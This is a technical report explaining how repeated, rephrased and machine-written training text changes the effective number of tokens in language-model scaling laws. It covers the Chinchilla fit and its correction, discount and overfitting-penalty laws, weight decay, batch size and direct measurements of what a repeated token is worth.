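# How synthetic and repeated text changes the effective number of training tokens

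## Training loss, model size and the assumption that every token is new

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its developers run a very large body of text through the network in batches and adjust its internal numbers after each batch to improve the predictions. The improvement depends on the size of the network and the amount of text, and this relationship is regular enough that researchers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to many small training runs and use it to forecast the result of a large one.

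The best-known scaling laws use a plain count of the training text, which works when all of the text is new to the model and written by people. Developers now train a model on the same text several times, have other models rephrase it, and collect web pages written by chatbots. A thousand words of this mixture may improve a model less than a thousand words of new human text. The effective number of training tokens is a corrected count, equal to the amount of new human text that would have brought the model to the same quality of prediction.

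### Tokens, loss and epochs

A token is the unit of text that a language model processes. It can be a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark, and averages about three quarters of an English word. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, and tokenizers differ slightly. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) compared five recent tokenizers and measured between 4.64 and 4.84 bytes of English web text per token, where a byte is one letter or space in plain English. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

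At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so the loss is zero if that probability was one and 0.69 if it was one half. Averaging over many tokens gives the loss in nats per token, the unit used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early and influential study of scaling. An average of 2.53 is about equivalent to guessing uniformly among twelve or thirteen tokens. The loss that matters is the held-out loss, measured on text kept out of training, because a model can score well on its training text by memorizing it.

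Models with different tokenizers predict different units of text, so their losses per token are not directly comparable. Researchers instead compare bits per byte, which they calculate by dividing the loss by 0.693 to convert nats to bits, then by the average number of bytes per token. At 4.7 bytes per token, a loss of 2.53 nats per token is 0.78 bits per byte.

An epoch is one pass over a body of text. If a model trains for k epochs on U fresh tokens, each counted once, it processes D = kU tokens in total. For example, *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a current pair of models trained for four epochs on about 570 billion distinct tokens of high-quality web text, or about 2.28 trillion training tokens.

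### The Chinchilla law

Most later work starts from the formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to the losses of more than 400 models. These ranged from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and the training sets from 5 to 500 billion tokens. The formula took the name of Chinchilla, the model they built to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

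L is the loss, and E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and the training set become, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a natural text. The size term, A/N^α, is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the data term, B/D^β, is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. When β is 0.37, doubling D reduces the data term by a little over a fifth.

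Training also uses compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations and estimate as about 6ND, a rule of thumb from the 2020 study. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to be trained on fewer tokens. The 2020 study recommended using ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and the training set only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

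The constants published in the Chinchilla paper did not match its rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a chart and found that the published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla team had averaged their error measure instead of summing it, which made their fitting program stop too early, and they had rounded the published exponents too coarsely. A corrected fit gave an optimal ratio of about 20.

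| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

For a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the corrected constants give a size term of 0.357 and a data term of 0.356, and adding E gives a loss of 2.53 nats per token. Training takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. The same compute could train a model with two billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, which would reach a loss of 2.556, or one with half a billion parameters on 40 billion tokens, which would reach 2.548. Both losses are only slightly higher. The advice on allocation has held up partly because loss changes so little when the split between parameters and tokens shifts.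 *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original method under a series of perturbations and confirmed it.

### Repeats, rewrites and machine-written pages

D in the formula counts every token processed, whether the model is seeing it for the first time or the fourth. This made no difference for Hoffmann and colleagues, because they trained on fewer tokens than their corpus contained, which a footnote calls "the infinite data regime". Every batch was new to the model, so they could even use the training loss in place of the held-out loss. When text repeats, D is larger than the number of new tokens, and the training loss can no longer stand in for the held-out loss. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) notes that the fit relied on single-epoch training and that its predictions were not guaranteed to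 hold for repeated data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point and treats it as more urgent, because training compute now grows faster than the supply of high-quality text.

Developers mostly repeat text on purpose, because they have plenty of mediocre text but too little good text. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) give the calculation for their model Soofi S in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. The pool for its main training phase held about 16.35 trillion tokens before repetition and 23.05 trillion after. High-quality and synthetic web text was used for two to six epochs, medium-quality text was not repeated, and the best German web pages, which were scarce, were used for 8.4 epochs.

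Developers also rewrite training text deliberately. For Trinity Large, a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. About 6.5 trillion of these were web documents that a language model had rephrased, for instance as questions and answers or in a more instructive tone. A rewritten document is a new sequence of tokens, but much of its content repeats the original, and a formula with a single D counts it the same as entirely new text.

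Web crawls also collect machine-written text that developers did not seek out. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable web pages contained text that a model had generated or edited, and that this share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reported a much lower figure of 10% of English pages in a July 2026 sample, though over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT appeared. The gap probably comes from method. The Pew team counted pages that one detector flagged for substantial AI involvement, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for detectors' mistakes, including the machine-written pages they miss. Language cannot explain the gap, because Visokay and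 colleagues found more AI text on English pages than on others. Both figures are shares of pages, so a page with one machine-edited paragraph counts as much as a page that a chatbot wrote entirely. The share of tokens could be quite different, and could change again after a developer filters the crawl for quality.

### Effective tokens by inversion

One way to put all this text on a common scale is to run the law backwards. Normally one puts in N and D and gets a loss. Suppose instead that a training run has finished, on whatever mixture of repeats and rewrites, and its held-out loss is known. One can then solve for the number of fresh tokens that would have given that loss in a single pass:

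effective tokens = [B / (L − E − A/N^α)]^(1/β)

The idea of an effective amount of data is older than the Chinchilla law. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measured how much earlier training on ordinary text helped a model that then learned Python. It estimated how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss without that earlier training. For a model with 40 million parameters that had seen 300,000 characters of Python, the additional Python needed was about a thousand times that amount.

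If the one-billion-parameter model's 20 billion training tokens had included many repeats, its loss might have been 2.55 instead of 2.53. Subtracting E and the size term from 2.55 leaves 0.376. Dividing B by 0.376 gives about 5,550, and raising that to the power 1/0.3658 gives 17.2 billion. Training on the 20 billion tokens would therefore have reduced the loss as much as training on about 17 billion new tokens.

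In this example, raising the loss by 0.02 nats per token (about 0.006 bits per byte) lowers the effective token count by 14%. Near this loss, each 0.01 nats changes the count by roughly 8%, and Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses off the original chart to within 0.01 nats at best. The count is even more sensitive for larger runs, because the data term is smaller and the curve is flatter. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term is only 0.075 nats, and a loss 0.01 nats higher would cut the count to 1.0 trillion. Chai and Xiong (2026) had the same problem in their experiments for *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, so they estimated effective tokens directly from measured single-epoch runs instead of using a fitted law.

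The answer also depends on the constants. At one billion parameters, the two sets in the table happen to agree almost exactly, and the original set converts a loss of 2.55 into 17.4 billion tokens. At 70 billion parameters, a loss of 1.974 corresponds to 1.4 trillion tokens under the corrected constants but about 460 billion under the original ones. The form of the equation is also open to dispute. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative that, on a full set of runs called Farseer, roughly halved the Chinchilla formula's error within the range of the data and more than halved it for larger training sets, although the two were about equally wrong at the farthest extrapolations. Errors of this size matter little when choosing between a larger model and more data, since a moderately wrong choice raises the loss by only a few hundredths of a nat. They can ruin an effective-token count, however,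 because it depends on differences that small.

Droste and colleagues use "effective tokens" to mean D, the total after repetition with every repeat counted in full, which is 23.05 trillion in their case. In this report, effective tokens discount the repeats, so their number can be much smaller than D for the same corpus.

### Compute-limited, data-limited and parameter-constrained training

How much a repeated token matters depends on whether the developer is short of compute or text. Training is compute-limited when text is plentiful and the number of operations is fixed. The standard example is Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained with about as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.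 When training is compute-limited, a repeated token takes the place of a new one that the developer could have used.

In data-limited training, by contrast, compute is available but the text has run out. Muennighoff and colleagues give the examples of Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian, which each have about 100 million tokens in a filtered web corpus. The Chinchilla rule would match that with a model of about 7 million parameters trained for one epoch. In their experiments with 100 million tokens, the best loss came from models 20 to 60 times that size, trained for 20 to 60 times as long, using around 7,000 times the compute. There were no new tokens for the repeats to displace, so even repeats that counted for much less than new tokens were useful as long as the loss kept falling.

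In parameter-constrained training, model size is capped because the model has to fit in a phone's memory or be cheap to run for many users. The size term is therefore fixed, and on the corrected constants a one-billion-parameter model cannot get below about 2.17 nats per token, whatever its training set. Developers can reduce only the data term, so they train far past 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses is optimal only for a fixed training budget. In *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024) trained models of 25 million to 1.5 billion parameters at Meta. Their largest training set, 10 billion tokens, gave the smallest model 400 fresh tokens per parameter, and about 9.5 epochs raised that to some 3,800 training tokens per parameter.

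## Repeated text: diminishing value and overfitting

Inverting the Chinchilla law gives an effective token count only after a run finishes. A developer deciding how often to repeat a corpus needs to predict the count beforehand from the number of fresh tokens U and the number of epochs k. Muennighoff and colleagues published a formula for this in 2023, and most later work either builds on it or challenges it.

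### A fixed discount for every repeat

They assumed that a model learns less from a text each time it reads it, and that every repeat is worth a fixed fraction r of the one before. The first pass over the corpus is worth U tokens, the second rU, the third r²U, and so on. After k epochs the total is a geometric series:

effective tokens = U + rU + r²U + … + r^(k−1)U

The repeats, which are all the terms after the first, add up to U × M(1 − r^(k−1)), where M = r/(1 − r). As k grows, r^(k−1) shrinks to nothing and the repeats approach a total of MU. M is therefore the ceiling, the most extra data that reuse can yield as a multiple of the fresh tokens. When r is close to one, r^(k−1) is nearly equal to e^(−(k−1)/M), which gives the form that Muennighoff and colleagues used:

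effective tokens = U[1 + M(1 − e^(−(k−1)/M))]

In their worked example, each repeat keeps 75% of the previous one's value, so M is 3. Five epochs over one unit of text are worth 1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42 + 0.32, or about 3.05 units. The exponential version gives 3.21 units, which changes the data term of the loss by only 1.8%. The total never exceeds 4 units, no matter how many epochs follow.

Real text lost value with repetition much more slowly than that. Fitting the formula to 182 training runs gave an M of 15.4, so each repeat is worth about 94% of the one before. At that rate, two epochs are worth 1.97 times the fresh corpus, four are worth 3.7 times, and sixteen are worth 10.6 times. The total can never exceed 16.4 times, however many epochs are run.

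Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters, on subsets of a filtered web crawl called C4, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. They always repeated the whole corpus, since repeating a small part of it many times does a separate kind of damage. In one set of experiments they fixed the model and the compute and replaced fresh text with repeats. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a held-out loss only 0.5% higher than the same model reading 178 billion fresh tokens once. Scores on 19 language tasks, measured on a smaller model, also held up until about four epochs. These results led to the rule of thumb that training for up to four epochs does almost no harm compared with using fresh text. Further repetition still gave useful gains until around 16 epochs.

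Repeating text has almost no effect on the loss, but it has a larger effect on the effective token count. With the constants Muennighoff and colleagues used, a 0.5% difference in loss is about 0.011 nats, and inverting the scaling law gives roughly 17% fewer effective tokens. Their own formula predicts a shortfall of 7%.

"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" also discounts parameters. In the Chinchilla formula, going from one billion to ten billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the corpus holds a billion tokens or just one, which cannot be right. The paper therefore takes the model size that the Chinchilla rule would pair with U fresh tokens, about one parameter for every 20 tokens, and applies the same saturating curve to any parameters beyond it. The ceiling came out at 5.3 for these excess parameters and 15.4 for repeated text. Extra parameters therefore lose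 their value sooner than extra epochs, and a developer who is short of text should train a smaller model for longer. For example, Galactica, a science model with 120 billion parameters, was trained for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion tokens. By the paper's calculation, 40 billion parameters and 12.75 epochs would have been a better use of the same compute.

The value of M depends heavily on these modelling choices. When Muennighoff and colleagues discounted only the data, not the parameters, they got an M of 2.9 from the same 182 runs. When they replaced the exponential with the exact geometric series, the fit improved slightly and each repeat lost only about 1% of its value, which implies an M of about 95. The runs clearly show that repeats lose value, but they are not enough to determine how quickly. Chai and Xiong later measured that rate directly.

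### When more epochs make the model worse

Under any discount of this kind, effective tokens grow at least slightly with every epoch, so the predicted loss can level off but cannot rise. In practice, a model that rereads the same text often enough overfits: it starts to memorize that text, and its loss on other text rises. Muennighoff and colleagues found that models trained on the same text for 44 epochs ended with far higher losses than the law predicted. They left most such runs out of the fit, on the grounds that a developer can stop training or use a smaller model. They also tried a formula that allowed the loss to rise, but it made repeated text lose value too slowly.

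Lovelace and colleagues put the rise back in. They fitted the ordinary Chinchilla law to single-epoch runs, used it to predict the multi-epoch runs as if every repeat were fresh, and looked at how far the real losses lay above the predictions. The gap grew with the number of repeats, was larger for bigger models and was smaller when there was more fresh text. Their simplest law adds one term for it:

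L = E + A/N^α + B/(kU)^β + P(k−1)N/U

Repeated tokens count in full in the data term, and a separate term adds a penalty for repetition. The penalty is proportional to the number of repeats, k − 1, and to the number of parameters per fresh token, N/U. The constant of proportionality, P, is the only new constant, and its fitted value is 0.023 for ordinary training settings.

The table applies their constants to a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million fresh tokens. It shows the predicted loss in nats per token if repeats count as fresh, if they are discounted with M = 7.8 (the best fit to these runs), and if they count in full with the penalty added.

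| Epochs | Repeats as fresh | Repeats discounted | Repeats penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 3.54 | 3.55 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 3.27 | 3.32 | 3.36 |
| 8 | 3.07 | 3.17 | 3.27 |
| 16 | 2.92 | 3.08 | 3.36 |

With the penalty, the loss is lowest at about eight epochs, and sixteen epochs give no lower a loss than four despite using four times the compute. Eight epochs count as about four times as many effective tokens as the fresh corpus, and sixteen as only about three times as many. Under this law, the effective token count can fall as training continues, which is impossible under a fixed discount.

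The one-parameter form is crude, giving a penalty of 0.20 nats at eight epochs in this example, while the most detailed form gives about 0.135. The detailed form is P(k−1)^δ(N/U^γ)^κ, with separate exponents for repeats, model size and fresh text. The fitted δ is 1.68, so doubling the number of repeats more than triples the penalty, and each epoch adds more to it than the last. With the other two fitted exponents, doubling the model's size multiplies the penalty by about 2.5, and doubling the fresh text cuts it by a little under half. An intermediate form, which adds only an exponent on N/U, hardly improves on the one-parameter form.

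Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion fresh tokens from FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, for up to 16 epochs. The multi-epoch runs covered only models with 25 to 500 million parameters and 50 to 800 million fresh tokens. On the 81 multi-epoch runs at ordinary settings, the discount law accounted for 58% of the variation in loss, the one-parameter penalty for 95% and the four-parameter form for 99%. P differed by only 5% in a second sweep on a more heavily filtered corpus.

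They also fitted every form to the runs published by Muennighoff and colleagues, this time keeping runs of up to 64 epochs. The one-parameter penalty explained 94% of the variation among the multi-epoch runs, compared with 84% for the discount law, or 87% with the discount on parameters included. The penalty's form therefore fitted well on data that played no part in its design, but its coefficient, P, was 0.0029 on the older runs, about an eighth of its value on the new ones. A developer therefore cannot take P from one training set-up and use it in another.

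### A larger model or more epochs

A better fit to finished runs does not guarantee better decisions about new ones, so Lovelace and colleagues tested the decisions each law leads to. For a given amount of fresh text and compute, they worked out the combination of model size and epochs that each law predicts to be best, then trained all three models. They refitted the discount law's constants to the new runs. The table shows each model's size, number of epochs and perplexity (e raised to the loss, so lower is better).

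| Fresh tokens | Compute (operations) | Chinchilla law | Discount law | Penalty law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | 5 × 10^18 | 280M, 12 epochs: 25.31 | 500M, 7 epochs: 23.91 | 700M, 5 epochs: 22.90 |
| 500M | 1 × 10^19 | 390M, 8 epochs: 18.95 | 550M, 6 epochs: 18.65 | 700M, 5 epochs: 18.48 |
| 500M | 2 × 10^19 | 700M, 10 epochs: 20.44 | 950M, 7 epochs: 19.34 | 2.2B, 3 epochs: 17.73 |

In the first row, the difference between 25.31 and 22.90 is 0.10 nats, which is large by the standards of scaling laws. The last two rows use the same 500 million fresh tokens, but the last has twice the compute. A developer who followed the Chinchilla law or the discount law would have used the extra compute and ended up with a worse model. Only the penalty law's split improved with the extra compute, using a model of 2.2 billion parameters, more than four times the size of the largest model in the multi-epoch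 runs.

The preference for larger models follows from the formulas for compute and the repetition penalty. Compute is about 6NkU, so if compute and fresh text U are fixed, kN is fixed too, and a larger model repeats the text fewer times. The penalty P(k−1)N/U equals P(kN − N)/U, so with kN fixed, it falls as N rises.

This is the opposite of the advice from 2023, and Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the older law. Muennighoff and colleagues took the constants for the basic Chinchilla terms from 54 data points that Hoffmann and colleagues had obtained on C4, with a different tokenizer and training code, instead of fitting them to their own models. Those constants explain only 71% of the variation in the 29 single-epoch runs of the 2023 sweep, which involve no repetition, while constants fitted to those runs explain 99%. With the borrowed constants, the discount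 on parameters was mostly compensating for errors in the basic terms. Refitting raised the discount's ceiling from 5.3 to about 3,300, which amounts to no discount, and the 2023 law then also implied using larger models and fewer epochs.

The 2023 paper had one direct test in its favour, however. With 25 billion fresh tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 operations, a model with 27% fewer parameters than the Chinchilla rule prescribed, trained for correspondingly more epochs, reached a lower loss. The refit is consistent with this result. With the constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the C4 runs, the smaller model's predicted loss is still about 0.005 nats lower. At that scale there is about a third of a parameter per fresh token, the overfitting penalty is around 0.006 nats for both models, and the best split between parameters and epochs depends almost entirely on the base constants. The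 advice to prefer larger models is best supported when there are more parameters than fresh tokens, as there were in the tests.

### Regularization

Both laws describe models trained in a particular way, and weight decay, the most common guard against overfitting, changes their constants a great deal. It shrinks every parameter slightly toward zero at each update, so the model keeps only patterns that the text continues to reinforce. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated their sweep with strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 3.0 instead of the usual 0.1, P fell from 0.023 to 0.013, 0.0071 and 0.0008, respectively. A strength of 1.0 therefore removes about 70% of the penalty compared with 0.1.

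Strong weight decay makes the model worse when text is plentiful. The fitted irreducible loss, E, rose from 1.84 at the usual strength to 2.05 at 1.0 and 2.79 at 3.0, so E in these fits evidently depends partly on the training recipe and not only on the language. Strong decay becomes the better choice once a developer has enough compute to repeat the text many times. With 250 million fresh tokens, the law predicts the crossover at about 3 × 10^18 operations. At 10^19 operations, a one-billion-parameter model trained with strong decay for six epochs reached a perplexity of 20.34.

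In the corresponding run at ordinary decay, the law predicted that the best split would be 3 billion parameters trained for two epochs. That model reached a perplexity of 23.13, slightly worse than the 22.91 that a 700-million-parameter model had reached with half the compute. The grid had no model above about one billion parameters, and the law seems to overestimate the benefit of size beyond that range.

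Strong decay also makes the older law fit much better. At a strength of 1.0, the simple discount accounts for 95% of the variation among multi-epoch runs, up from 58%, and M rises from 7.8 to 14. Muennighoff and colleagues had suspected that better regularization would stop excess parameters and epochs from doing harm, and this result partly supports that.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model can get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They worked mainly with 200 million tokens of web text. At the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each. They then tuned weight decay too, and the best value for the two largest models was 3.2, more than 30 times the usual one. With weight decay tuned, the loss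 fell steadily as models grew to 1.4 billion parameters, about 140 times the size the Chinchilla rule recommends for 200 million tokens. Extrapolating the curve to an infinitely large model gave a loss of 3.43, against 3.75 for the ordinary recipe.

Their other large gain came from ensembles. They trained several models separately on the same text, with different random starting points and data orders, and averaged the predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models beat the 3.43 they had estimated for a single infinitely large model. They estimated that an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models would reach 3.17.

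Kim and colleagues converted these losses into data by estimating how much text the ordinary recipe would have needed to match them. It would have needed 2.1 times as much text to match the regularized 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3.75 times as much to match an ensemble of five such models. Both figures come from models that were actually trained, whereas the headline figure of 5.17 times is for the infinite limit and rests on one extrapolation on top of another. The ordinary recipe already repeats its text, so these multipliers come on top of the gain from repetition and are not effective tokens in the single-pass sense.

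Ensembles take a lot of compute to use, since every prediction requires running every member. One way around this is to train a single model on text the ensemble generates. A 300-million-parameter model trained on a mixture of the original text and new text from an eight-model ensemble reached a loss of 3.36, against 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original text alone and 3.32 for the whole ensemble. In another test, on mathematical web pages, an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens outperformed the default recipe on all 73 billion.

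Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a similar effect of weight decay. For a model with 257 million parameters and 100 million fresh training tokens, tuning weight decay lowered the loss from 3.88 to 3.42. They then added a second form of regularization, in which the model also trains on copies of the text with random tokens blanked out, and estimated that this was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much fresh text.

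Their scaling law drops the epoch count altogether, because they tuned the number of epochs separately for each combination of model size and fresh text:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The formula, which they call SoftQ, puts size and data inside one bracket because the two interact. In the Chinchilla law, going from 100 to 400 million fresh tokens lowers the loss by the same amount at every model size. In their runs, the gain was larger for larger models, which have the capacity to use the extra text. The constant ρ sets how sharply the loss passes from being limited by size to being limited by data. On their 20 combinations, SoftQ's typical error was 0.008 nats, against 0.027 for the Chinchilla law and 0.023 for the discount law. SoftQ also fit the data from Kim and colleagues better, but they did not compare it with the overfitting penalty. The fit should not be extrapolated far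 beyond its 400 million tokens, because its loss floor, E, is 0.31 nats per token, while most fits to web text put the floor near 1.9.

Batch size, the amount of text that the model processes between updates, affects how many times text can be repeated before repetition stops helping, as weight decay does. Smaller batches give noisier updates, and the noise seems to make memorization harder. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on one billion fresh tokens. Reducing the batch from 512 sequences, a fairly conventional size, to 64 raised the best number of epochs from 8 to 20 and lowered the loss from 3.12 to 2.98. Then cutting the documents into new sequences for every epoch and adding weight decay to the model's table of token representations raised the best number of epochs to 32. For a model with 153 million parameters, the same two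 steps raised it from 40 to 112 and then to 240.

With the P that Lovelace and colleagues fitted at ordinary weight decay, the one-parameter penalty predicts that training the larger of these models should stop after four or five epochs. This describes their recipe fairly well but is a poor guide to Min's. Min also found that, at a batch size of 64, the best weight decay for a single epoch was still the best after 20, so strong decay may help in the other experiments partly because it compensates for large batches.

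Small batches also lengthen training because they require more updates, and each update must finish before the next can start. Extra processors can make each update faster, but they do not reduce the number of updates. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion fresh tokens would need more than 20 years of training to get close to its best loss.

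## Measuring what a repeated token is worth

The discount law and the overfitting penalty are formulas fitted to many runs at once, so their estimate of a repeated token's worth depends on all the other constants in the fit. Chai and Xiong measured that worth more directly by training models of the same size on repeated and on fresh text and comparing the losses.

### The value and the cost of repeats

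Suppose a developer trains a model for four epochs on one billion fresh tokens. Chai and Xiong compare a run like this with two single-epoch runs of the same model. The first reads the same billion tokens once. The drop in loss from one epoch to four is the value of the repeats, which matters most to a developer who has no more text and has to decide whether to keep training. The second reads four billion fresh tokens, which takes the same compute as the repeated run and usually gives a lower loss. Chai and Xiong call this gap the excess loss, and it measures how much higher the loss is with repeats than with fresh text. The same four-epoch run can look like a success or a failure depending on which comparison a paper reports.

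To put the value in tokens, they find U_eq, the number of fresh tokens that would have given the repeated run's loss in a single epoch. This is the effective token count. They then divide the gain by the number of repeated tokens:

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

If η is one, the repeats were as good as fresh text, and if it is zero, they added nothing. A negative η means repetition left the model worse than a single epoch would have. Because η averages over all the repeats, if it falls as epochs are added, a token in the last epoch is worth less than η.

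In one experiment, a model with 59 million parameters was trained for one epoch on one billion tokens of web text and reached a held-out loss of 1.134 bits per byte. Training for four epochs on the same tokens lowered the loss to 1.067, which is 0.006 higher than the 1.061 reached after one epoch on four billion fresh tokens. A smooth curve through the two single-epoch losses passes 1.067 at about 3.4 billion tokens. The three billion repeated tokens therefore lowered the loss about as much as 2.4 billion fresh ones would have, which makes η about 0.81. The table gives the same calculation for larger models, with losses in bits per byte.

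| Parameters | 1B tokens, one epoch | 1B tokens, four epochs | 4B fresh tokens, one epoch | Effective tokens | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59M | 1.134 | 1.067 | 1.061 | 3.4B | 0.81 |
| 252M | 1.084 | 1.007 | 0.996 | 3.1B | 0.72 |
| 511M | 1.095 | 0.994 | 0.979 | 3.2B | 0.72 |
| 1B | 1.070 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 2.8B | 0.59 |

All four models gained from the extra epochs, but the repeats were worth less to the largest model. The exact values of η depend on the curve drawn between the two measured points. For the largest model, making that curve much steeper or flatter gives an η between 0.51 and 0.63.

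### Why a fitted law gives unreliable values

Fitting one scaling law to all the runs and solving it for η would take less compute. Chai and Xiong tried this and found two problems. The first is that a discount law cannot describe a run that repetition has made worse than a single epoch. Of the 80 repeated runs they could compare with a single-epoch run on the same text, 21 ended with a higher loss, by as much as 3.21 bits per byte.

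Including runs that repeat data distorts the rest of the fit. The exponent on the data term, β, rose from 0.19 with single-epoch runs alone to 1.04 with both kinds. The resulting law predicted a loss of 1.79 for a model trained on fresh text, but the measured loss was 1.28. Adding a separate penalty for repetition, as Lovelace and colleagues do, cut the typical error from about 13% to 3%.

The other problem is that any inversion is sensitive to small errors in loss. A 59-million-parameter model trained twice on the same 25 billion tokens reached a loss of 1.0308 bits per byte, and one trained once on 50 billion fresh tokens reached 1.0296. The estimated η is 0.85, but moving the repeated run's loss by 0.002 in either direction gives values from 0.63 to 1.12. Chai and Xiong treat any difference below 0.002 as unresolved, because changing only the random seed can shift the loss by about that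 much.

Measured curves have this weakness too, but a fitted law adds its own errors. When Chai and Xiong inverted a law fitted to their main experiment, η showed no consistent trend with training tokens per parameter, but it rose clearly when they used the measured curves. This may partly explain why *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026), which inverted a fitted law, found the opposite trend.

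### When repeats fall to half value

The main experiment was a grid of 175 runs on web text, covering five model sizes from 23 to 361 million parameters, seven lengths from 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter (D/N), and 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs. At each size and length, every run took the same number of steps on the same schedule, so only the share of repeated text differed. Chai and Xiong also trained five shorter single-epoch runs at each size to extend the fresh-text curves down to small amounts of data.

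A second epoch was nearly as good as fresh text everywhere on the grid, with η between 0.87 and 1.02. These values are the least precise, because the excess loss after two epochs is often close to the 0.002 threshold. After eight epochs, η was zero or below for the shortest runs (5 training tokens per parameter) but about 0.65 for the longest (300 tokens per parameter). Model size made little difference at a fixed D/N. At eight epochs or more, the η values for the five sizes were within 0.10 of each other at every training length.

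Chai and Xiong summarize this with a critical epoch count, the number of epochs at which η falls to one half:

critical epochs ≈ 2.7 (D/N)^0.24

The measured half-value point was four to five epochs at up to 20 training tokens per parameter, about seven to eight at 100, and ten to twelve at 300. The discount law, with its ceiling of 15.4, gives about 25 epochs for every model and training length.

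These results are consistent with the rule that up to four epochs do almost no harm. At four epochs and 20 training tokens per parameter, the excess loss is only about 0.01 bits per byte, which a developer can ignore. The repeated tokens are still worth only a little more than half as much as fresh ones. Both are true because, at that point, even a large amount of fresh text lowers the loss only slightly.

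### Predicting the cost from extra epochs and fresh text

The excess loss followed one combination of the counts across the whole grid:

excess loss ≈ 0.0203 z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (k − 1) N_total / U

N_total is the number of parameters including the embeddings (the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary), while N in D/N excludes them. z is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of fresh tokens per parameter, the same combination as in the one-parameter overfitting penalty. The formula accounts for 96% of the variation among the 113 repeated runs with an excess loss above 0.002. Counting the embeddings matters for small models, because they make up 53% of the smallest model on the grid and only 15% of the largest. Without them, the fit needs an extra correction for model size.

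The 59-million-parameter model in the table has roughly 86 million parameters with embeddings included. Four epochs on a billion tokens then give z = 3 × 0.086 = 0.26, and the formula predicts an excess loss of about 0.005 bits per byte, close to the measured 0.006. For the one-billion-parameter model, z is about 3.1 and the predicted excess loss is 0.068, almost three times the measured 0.024. That model is larger than any on the grid and was trained on fewer tokens per parameter. In another set of runs, on mixed text, Chai and Xiong also had to add a factor that reduces the predicted excess loss as models grow. The direction of the effect seems reliable, but the formula probably overstates the excess loss for large models.

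The formula also explains why the critical epoch count rises with the length of training. Longer training at the same number of epochs means more fresh tokens per parameter, and the excess loss falls almost in inverse proportion to that number. The benefit of more fresh text shrinks much more slowly, so the harm from a repeat becomes small in comparison.

The coefficient depends heavily on the training recipe. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), both of which reduce overfitting. At about 4.5 bytes per token, their 0.0203 bits per byte is roughly 0.06 nats per token. That is nearly three times the 0.023 that Lovelace and colleagues fitted at ordinary weight decay, and about twenty times their estimate for the older runs by Muennighoff and colleagues. Some of this gap must come from differences in tokenizers, text and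 optimizers, but Lovelace and colleagues found that weight decay alone can change the coefficient severalfold. With weight decay, the critical epoch count will probably be higher than the formula gives.

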